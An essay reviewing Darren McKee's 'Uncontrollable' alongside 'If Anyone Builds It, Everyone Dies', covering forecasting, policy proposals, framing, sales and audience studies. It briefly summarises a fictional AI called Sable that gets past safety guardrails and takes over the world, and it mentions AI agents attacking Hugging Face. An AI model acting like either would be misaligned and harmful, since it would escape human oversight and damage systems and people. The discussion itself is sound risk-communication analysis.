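McKee's story about flight is about people who thought a technology was much further away than it was. In 1903, the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. Even one of the brothers had said in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. So being close to a technology doesn't guarantee a good forecast, which is a problem for McKee too, since he uses the opinions of people close to AI as a signal.

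McKee also asks readers to imagine hearing in 2006, when marijuana was illegal throughout the United States, that within 15 years a government would give it away to get people vaccinated during a pandemic. He says this happened in Washington State. The state actually let licensed shops give a free joint to adults who got vaccinated there, but predicting that in 2006 would have sounded just as ridiculous. McKee then invents a similar prediction for the 2030s, in which someone gives away mushrooms to persuade people to download antivirus software during a worldwide cyberattack.

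These cases show that surprises are common and that "it sounds absurd" is a poor reason to dismiss something. They can't show that this particular surprise is coming, because McKee chose cases in which the surprising thing happened, and far more predictions that seemed equally odd came to nothing.

Failures in the other direction are just as easy to find. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) lists catastrophes that never came, including Malthus's population collapse, the Y2K computer bug and Yudkowsky's own earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Y2K is a poor example because programmers spent years fixing the bug, and a successful repair can look like a false alarm. The reviewer also fairly notes that someone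 who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. Even so, a reader who had heard about Simon as well as the Wright brothers would consider a wider range of dates, not just earlier ones.

### Forecasting and foresight

Forecasting means estimating the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date. McKee wants people to make forecasts, but he also recommends foresight, which tests people's assumptions against several plausible futures without first deciding how likely each one is.

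For example, participants might imagine that AGI arrived in 10 years and ask what must have happened along the way, then do the same for 20 and 30 years. Someone who finds the 10-year story easy to tell may realise that they had no good reason to rule it out. Participants can also follow the consequences of a development. McKee gave Greenberg the example of the image generator DALL-E. When it appeared, participants might have predicted that more people would make pictures, then that artists would have less work, and then asked what would follow from that. Later, they can use data to decide which possibilities deserve a policy.

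Greenberg asked how to tell which scenarios are likely. McKee called this "a tricky business" and suggested looking at history and trends. He admitted that with an open mind "very little ends up not being plausible", and that foresight doesn't lead to obvious policy recommendations. A foresight exercise that lasts an afternoon may leave people feeling that they know less than before, but one that lasts months can help them work out which futures are more likely and which they can influence.

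Foresight can help a forecaster who has considered too few futures, but it can't replace forecasting. A government with a limited budget still has to decide whether to spend more on pandemics or on AI, which requires at least a rough idea of the odds. McKee more modestly hopes that foresight would improve public debate, where people tend to reduce a long conversation full of doubts to someone's estimate of a 10% or 90% chance of extinction.

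### Whether anyone can stay neutral

McKee thinks that being uncertain doesn't really let readers avoid taking a side. Some people believe AI needs no special action and others want action immediately, so a person who does nothing because they are unsure in practice supports the first group. McKee makes a similar point on page 15, where he warns that others will decide for readers who don't engage.

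Greenberg replied that people have limited attention and can't look into everything, so doing the default about most things makes a lot of sense. McKee said that was fair. He didn't want to condemn anyone and wasn't fully confident in his argument, but he maintained that people's behaviour supports some policy outcome whatever they say they believe.

McKee is right about the effect of staying neutral, at least for people with some influence. A minister who shelves a bill because the evidence is unclear has decided that there will be no law for now. For most readers the effect is tiny, and the same argument applies to every other problem. Someone who spends the evening writing to their representative about AI has done nothing that evening about malaria. McKee, who told Greenberg that he still buys anti-malarial bed nets, wouldn't accuse that person of siding with people who don't care about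 malaria. The point about neutrality can't explain why AI deserves that person's time, so he still needs his arguments about risk and timing.

A person with no idea whether AI is dangerous can still support independent testing of powerful models, which would help everyone find out. Several of McKee's proposed policies are like this, and they suit an undecided reader better than having to choose between two camps.

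### If the response takes fifteen years

McKee's stronger argument for acting early is that society may need 10 or 20 years to respond, so even a distant danger calls for action now. Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will* had earlier made the related point that even experts mistakenly treat "not soon" as "never", and it quotes Stephen Hawking's 2014 comparison with aliens who announce that they will arrive in a few decades. The aliens' arrival is confirmed in Hawking's comparison, but McKee has to argue for early action without confirmation that the danger will come.

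Suppose the response takes 15 years. If superintelligence is 20 years away, people who start today will finish five years early. If they knew the date, they could wait five years and still finish just in time. But if superintelligence is 5 years away, people who start today will be a third of the way through when it arrives and will finish ten years late.

Not knowing when superintelligence will arrive makes waiting riskier. Suppose, for illustration, that it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 30 years from now. Starting a 15-year response today gives a 60% chance of finishing before it arrives. Waiting five years reduces that to 40%. This is the best version of McKee's argument because it requires readers only to admit that they can't rule out an early date.

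But the right action depends on how much time there is. With 20 years, it makes sense to train researchers and negotiate treaties. With 5 years, most of that would come too late, and governments would need measures that work quickly, such as limits on training the most powerful models. A plan that brings no benefits until its fifteenth year is useless if there are only 5, so the early steps need to be useful by themselves.

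The argument also depends on how slowly society responds. McKee's main evidence was that the world was no better prepared for the next pandemic, even just after Covid. Greenberg doubted that McKee believed this, and McKee retreated to saying that the picture was mixed. The first Covid vaccines were ready within a year, which shows that some responses can be very fast. The ozone layer, which McKee mentioned as an example of successful cooperation, fits his estimate better. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases could damage it, and governments agreed to limit them 13 years later, in 1987.

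Early work can also go out of date. McCluskey's worry about programming rules into AIs too limited to understand them seemed outdated to him within five years. That is a reason to prefer preparations useful for many kinds of AI, such as trained inspectors and the legal power to see what companies are building. It isn't much of a reason to wait, because people who wait don't learn how to make these preparations.

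McKee asks whether people would rather be overprepared or underprepared. Most would say overprepared, but they might answer differently if they knew what they would have to give up to prepare. Greenberg observed that some people cite uncertainty to call for precautions, while others cite the same uncertainty to call those people overconfident. McKee also uses uncertainty as a reason for hope. *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee* expresses slight disappointment that the book's reasons to be hopeful were uncertainty and the fact that despair doesn't help. Using uncertainty to support both precaution and hope is consistent, because someone who doesn't know how things will turn out has grounds for both fear and hope. But uncertainty alone doesn't determine how much of each they should feel.

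### A title without a question mark

The title *Uncontrollable* is more definite than the book itself, which contains many hedges. McKee told Greenberg that he could have added a question mark, but wanted to draw attention to the severity of the problem as quickly and directly as possible. He also pointed to the subtitle, which calls superintelligence a threat and doesn't say that disaster is certain. That defends the subtitle better than the title. A threat may never materialise, but "uncontrollable" implies that control is impossible, while the book argues only that people may not be able to control advanced AI.

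McKee kept robot heads and glowing eyes off the cover because the book isn't about robots, but some people still found the cover too dramatic. In a comment under his launch announcement, he replied that a title and cover have to be intriguing and quickly understood, and that no choice would please everyone. He found it alarming that the heads of leading AI companies believed their own product could lead to extinction, and said this "drove the cover". He added that the inside of the book "is more nuanced and cautious".

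This is a reasonable defence of an alarming cover, though the executives said that AI could lead to extinction, not that nobody could control it. Yudkowsky and Soares defend their even blunter title differently. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. They think death is very likely but don't claim certainty, so their title exaggerates their view only slightly. McKee's title is further from what he argues. The Charlatan's reviewer still took the more cautious claim from his book, writing that AI "may be uncontrollable" if people push its development too far.

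McCluskey says his complaints about the book are mostly about overconfidence and together reduce its value by perhaps 10%. The overconfidence complaint is weak for McKee's dates, since McCluskey himself thinks the shifting estimates reflect expert uncertainty fairly well. It is stronger where McKee explains how things work without using numbers, as when he dismisses Asimov's laws as not even remotely viable. He is less careful there than he is with probabilities. Newcomers will find a flat statement about what an AI could never do harder to question than "10 years, maybe 30," which is clearly a guess.

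## Comparison with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and other popular books

When *Uncontrollable* came out, general readers already had several books on the dangers of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) for people willing to follow long, abstract arguments. The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) suits popular science readers who enjoy speculating about the distant future. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) for both the public and his fellow AI researchers, who he thinks should build machines that remain unsure what people want. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is for people who like science reporting and follows the researchers who ran into the problem.

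*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) includes *Uncontrollable* in this line of books, shortly before *If Anyone Builds It*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, so the world should stop trying to build it. Like McKee, they were writing for a general audience, but he thought they had failed to reach it.

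### McKee's review and his conflict of interest

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2025) wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that he knew of no resource for laypeople half as good as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) at making the basic case. McKee asked in the comments whether he had read *Uncontrollable*. Shlegeris had seen copies around but hadn't read it, and offered to apologise if it turned out he should have recommended it.

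McKee then posted his own review, titled *An Unfortunate Miss*. He praised the new book for raising an important issue but judged *Uncontrollable* the better introduction for a layperson. In the review, he acknowledged his conflict of interest. He had told Shlegeris that he was "inherently conflicted" and that the opinion of someone else who had read both books would be worth more. He also said he had hoped the new book would clearly replace his.

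He spoke up anyway because many of the people he wants to reach read only a couple of non-fiction books a year and probably won't read two about AI. If so, the two books compete for the same readers. A commenter on Shlegeris's review expected the opposite, because *Superintelligence* had seemed to increase demand for similar books. That may be true of publishers and keen readers, but it doesn't help much with someone who will read only one book on the subject.

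### Parables or familiar experience

Yudkowsky and Soares open many chapters with parables, some about aliens. McKee disliked most of the parables. He thought the characters talked oddly because they had a point to make, and he preferred to start from things almost everyone has done, such as baking or tidying up. But he enjoyed the true story of leaded gasoline and wanted more like it.

In Transformer's *Book Review*, Shakeel Hashim criticizes the writing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* more harshly than McKee does, calling it "unbearably smug and self-satisfied". He only partly agrees with McKee about the parables. He finds them often effective but needlessly self-referential, as when one opens by reminding the reader that it is just a parable. Better editing could fix that without replacing the parables about aliens with examples about pizza.

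Other readers liked the parables. One commenter on McKee's review enjoyed every parable and found the leaded gasoline story one of the most boring. Another, replying to Shlegeris, thought the parables were much easier to follow than some of Yudkowsky's earlier dialogues. Another reader told Hashim that the book was quite readable, but added that he might be primed for the style because he had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of blog posts. These readers were comparing the book with Yudkowsky's older writing, which McKee's intended reader has never seen, so their enjoyment is weak evidence of how a newcomer would react.

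An author can give an invented alien exactly the features the argument needs, while a familiar example has features that don't fit, like the host whose stuffed closet harms nobody. But an invented story isn't evidence that anything like it ever happens. Leaded gasoline is better evidence, because companies sold it for decades despite warnings that lead was poisonous.

McKee and Hashim both liked the comparison between AI training and evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Training might similarly give an AI wants that its developers never intended. McKee complained that most people don't really know how evolution works, so the book needed to explain it more slowly, especially in the passage on sexual selection.

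Some research supports McKee's approach. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* suggests that examples people can easily imagine may raise more concern. Its hard-to-imagine example is a request for an AI to copy a strawberry down to the cellular level. The easier one describes AI systems that earn money, rent more hardware and grow into a "population" of billions. However, neither is an everyday experience, and the same research favours vivid stories about individual people, which *Uncontrollable* doesn't have.

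### Whether to tell a disaster story

*If Anyone Builds It* devotes three chapters to a fictional AI called Sable that takes over the world. *Uncontrollable* has no such scenario, and McKee had hoped to point readers to this one. He was disappointed because it felt like a story, and too many people already think of AI risk as science fiction. He wanted something closer to a foresight exercise that starts from real events and presents a range of possible outcomes.

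He also acknowledged a dilemma Greenberg had raised with him: critics can pick apart a specific story, but people can't picture a general warning. Adding detail makes a story feel more plausible, even though it makes the story less likely to happen. If a story has three steps, each with a 70% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Kraus's summary of the Sable plot has nine steps, from getting past the safety guardrails to launching space probes. If each of those also had a 70% chance, the chance of all nine would be about 4%.

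That would be the chance of this particular plot, but an AI that couldn't get into a biology laboratory might cause a disaster another way. To estimate the overall chance of disaster, the reader has to add up the chances of all the routes, and a single story doesn't help with that, however well told.

Kraus finds the story's details implausible, which is a better objection than that there are too many of them. When the story begins, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects AI when a terrible plague breaks out. Kraus thought society would have changed by the time such a powerful system existed. By 2026 companies and government institutes were testing leading models for misbehaviour, so he seems to have been right about the testing at least.

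Defenders of the story think it is what newcomers want. Shlegeris called this part of the book solid. A commenter on McKee's review was confident that most readers would much prefer a clear story to extrapolations, and thought the authors had protected themselves with caveats before, during and after the story. Even some people close to the project disagreed, including one who defended the book at length in the comments but didn't like the story.

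McCluskey found that McKee never quite explains in *Uncontrollable* how misalignment leads to extinction, and a scenario doesn't necessarily fill that gap. Hashim makes nearly the same complaint about *If Anyone Builds It*. He accepts that an AI's goals might differ from ours but isn't convinced that this would lead it to exterminate us, since humans haven't exterminated monkeys. A reader replied that human activity has endangered more than half of primate species, mostly as a side effect of taking their habitats. This is a good answer that illustrates the danger more clearly than Sable's microscopic factories do, and it would fit easily into a book like McKee's.

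### Safe innovation or a halt

McKee disagrees most with Yudkowsky and Soares about which policies to ask for. They want a treaty under which an international authority would monitor any cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more powerful AI techniques, and would back the treaty with the threat of bombing data centres. McKee found the eight-chip limit almost laughable, since companies already train their best models on tens of thousands of chips. He tried to take the proposal seriously but couldn't find an explanation of how governments, companies and billionaires would react, or why voters would keep a politician whose policy might severely damage the economy.

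Hashim is more sympathetic. He thinks it makes sense to shut everything down now if the next training run could kill everyone, but that the book needed to show why milder measures would fail. Collier argues in *More Was Possible* that the proposals depend on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman AI that leaves no time to learn from mistakes. She counts two sentences about it in the introduction and no defence of it. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't need a fast takeoff. She disagrees, and it is hard to see why people would get only one try if AI improved gradually enough for them to study each version.

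Supporters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answer that its authors don't need a finished plan. One commenter on McKee's review thought that the need for international agreements follows directly from the title, and that the authors were right not to invent details they didn't know. Another, replying to Shlegeris, argued that a moratorium is justified simply because alignment research is still so immature, whatever one thinks of the rest of the book.

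McKee calls for safe AI innovation. He thought arguing for something desirable was a better strategy than arguing against something, and added that strong enough safety requirements might slow development anyway. Greg Colbourn, who wanted a global moratorium, was sorry that McKee didn't call for one. But in *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee*, he noted that McKee's proposals on liability, recalls and evaluations could amount to a moratorium if governments fully implemented them.

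In his Bayesian Investor review, McCluskey finds McKee's policies too modest for a moonshot. He calls mandatory labels on AI content the least impressive of them, because a misaligned superintelligence or a professional disinformation agency would ignore the law. He considers stronger liability safer but thinks it might shift the most powerful AI to countries with weaker courts. Only the public funding for alignment research seems to him closely connected to the goal of building a safe superintelligence.

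McKee says his rivals' proposals are too demanding to be realistic, while McCluskey says McKee's own proposals fall short of his ambition. Both criticisms can be fair. Suppose a modest package has a 30% chance of becoming law and would remove a tenth of the danger, while a halt has a 2% chance and would remove nine-tenths. On average, the modest package then removes 3% of the danger and the halt removes 1.8%. If the halt's chance were 4%, it would remove 3.6%, more than the modest package. Nobody knows the real figures, and McKee put both strategies in the "unlikely" category.

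A big demand might also make smaller ones look moderate. One commenter on Shlegeris's review thought this was the purpose of the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another replied that people should say shocking things only if they believe them. Yudkowsky and Soares believe theirs, so the advice applies to people who would repeat their slogan without sharing their confidence.

### How long an introduction should be

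McKee thought *If Anyone Builds It* was at least 20% too short. Its audiobook runs for over six hours and the audiobook of *Uncontrollable* for over ten, and he estimated that his book was 40% to 60% longer. The difference is smaller in print, where *Uncontrollable* has 354 pages and *If Anyone Builds It* has 272. One Audible listener preferred McKee's narration at 1.2 times normal speed, so slow reading may explain part of the difference in audiobook length. *Uncontrollable* isn't unusually long for its subject, since Audible lists *Human Compatible* at 11 hours and 38 minutes.

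McKee wanted the extra pages for explanations and answers to common objections. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it might help if more people knew how spooked the experts are, but then say very little about those experts. They put much of the additional material online, with a QR code at the end of each chapter. McKee doubted that many readers would use the codes, especially audiobook listeners. A commenter who had worked on the website expected that most buyers wouldn't finish the book but many people would read some of the free material.

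Another commenter guessed that making the book 20% longer would lose 20% of its readers and convince an additional 5% of those who remained, and concluded that it would be a mistake. His conclusion depends on how many readers the short book convinces. Suppose 1,000 people would read the short book. If it would convince 100 of them, the longer book would convince 15% of its 800 readers, or 120 people, and do better. If the short book would convince 400, the longer one would convince 45% of 800, or 360, and do worse. By the commenter's guesses, the longer book does better unless the short one convinces at least 20% of its readers, which seems unlikely given its title.

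McKee strongly disagreed that readership would fall by 20% and thought it would hardly change. If it fell by only 2%, the longer book would do better in both examples, with 147 people against 100 and 441 against 400. He agreed with the commenter that a test would be nice but said it was impossible. That is too pessimistic, because a publisher could at least give short and long versions of a chapter to randomly chosen readers. This would show which version convinced more of them, but not how many people would buy the book.

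### Praise, sales and free copies

*Uncontrollable* came out with endorsements from Tegmark, the philosopher Will MacAskill and others, as McKee noted in *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*. Tegmark also endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so his praise doesn't show which book is better. The Audible page quotes him calling McKee's book "captivating, balanced and remarkably up-to-date", while Penguin's *Nate Soares* page quotes him calling the other "the most important book of the decade".

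William Kiely, a commenter on Shlegeris's review, ranks *Uncontrollable* above the books by Bostrom, Russell and Christian. He had given *If Anyone Builds It* a 75% chance of overtaking *Uncontrollable*. After listening to the audiobook, he didn't think it had, but he planned to read it again before deciding. McCluskey considers *Uncontrollable* easily the best introduction for newcomers. He thanks Kiely for pointing him to it, so the two recommendations aren't entirely independent.

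There is less evidence of how ordinary readers reacted. In April 2025 the book had 52 ratings on Goodreads, 30 of them five stars. One enthusiastic reviewer was a friend of McKee's, and another had received a free audiobook from him. Another reader became more open to the argument and more likely to read about it again, but complained that McKee's attempts to stir emotion hurt his credibility. She mentioned his question about using a phone with a 10% chance of exploding. A reviewer who remained unconvinced objected to the same comparison and called such metaphors "unpleasant emotional needling". Two reviewers are a small sample, but McKee could easily replace the example they both disliked.

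Another listing of *Uncontrollable* shows 60 ratings, averaging 4.2 stars. *Superintelligence* has about 21,600 ratings and *Human Compatible* about 5,100. Their averages are slightly lower, roughly 3.9 and 4.0, but both books have been out longer and have had a much wider range of readers. Even allowing for the extra years, *Uncontrollable* has reached far fewer people. The Audible page also advertises it as a number one bestseller on Amazon's Canadian site, without giving a category or date.

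Supporters tried to get Uncontrollable to more readers by giving it away. In December 2023, Colbourn offered to mail free copies to anyone who asked, especially people new to AI, and to fund local groups that wanted to distribute them. He soon moved the scheme to a service called Impact Books. He didn't report how many copies went out. People who request a free book about AI risk on a forum that discusses it are unlikely to be newcomers, so the offer probably reached newcomers only if those people passed their copies on, as he hoped.

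Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did much better commercially than *Uncontrollable*. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* puts it seventh in combined print and e-book non-fiction and eighth in hardcover non-fiction. According to its publisher, The New Yorker and The Guardian named it one of the best books of 2025. McKee pointed out that the AI safety community could account for 6,000 to 8,000 sales by itself, partly by funding book groups, and worried that people were buying the wrong book.

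A defender of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* told McKee that writing *Uncontrollable* did not appear to have "worked". The defender hadn't read the book, so he couldn't judge its quality, and he said the reasons might have nothing to do with it. McKee blamed his lack of name recognition, existing followers and institutional support. This is a convincing explanation for the sales, since Yudkowsky was already famous in the field and had an institute behind him. McKee added that people who read his book seem to really like it. But people who dislike a book seldom tell its author, and 11 of the 52 Goodreads ratings for *Uncontrollable* were three stars or fewer.

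Nearly everyone who publicly compared the books already cared about AI risk, as McKee acknowledged in his review. Shlegeris said he wasn't good at predicting how laypeople would respond, and Collier said she couldn't begin to guess. Their judgements of the arguments are useful, but they are mostly imagining someone else's reaction when they judge whether a book would persuade a newcomer.

### Tests on the public

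No controlled study compares *Uncontrollable* with *If Anyone Builds It*, or everyday examples with parables. The closest is an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned Americans to read one of five packets of articles and asked about their views of AI before and after. Four packets neutrally explained language models or recommendation systems, with or without wording that made the systems sound human. The fifth warned of catastrophic dangers. After excluding people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 815 participants, 97 of whom had read the warnings.

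The warnings substantially changed readers' views, while human-sounding wording made little or no difference. This is encouraging for both books because it shows that a short text can change minds, at least for a few minutes. It also suggests that what a text says may matter more than some of its author's stylistic choices. But Hou and colleagues varied only how human the wording sounded, and did not test the choice of examples.

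In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event featuring Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments raised by Kestin, and then took questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 percentage points and nobody lowered their estimate. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised theirs.

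Either author would hope for the larger effect on newcomers, but the study had no control group and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and started with an average estimate of about 50%, so it probably didn't include McKee's intended readers. Experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts safety texts to read and found only a slight, inconclusive increase in concern. The experts liked an excerpt from Russell best.

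CFG's *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, the main concern of both books, did worst in every demographic group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which used focus groups of conservatives and liberals, found that a case for safety guardrails worked when it began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and only then reached future catastrophes. A book has more time than a campaign message to build up to extinction, but McKee could use this order in a new edition, since his readers now have recent events to start from.

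Many people were worried about AI before either book appeared. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Uncontrollable* came out four months later.
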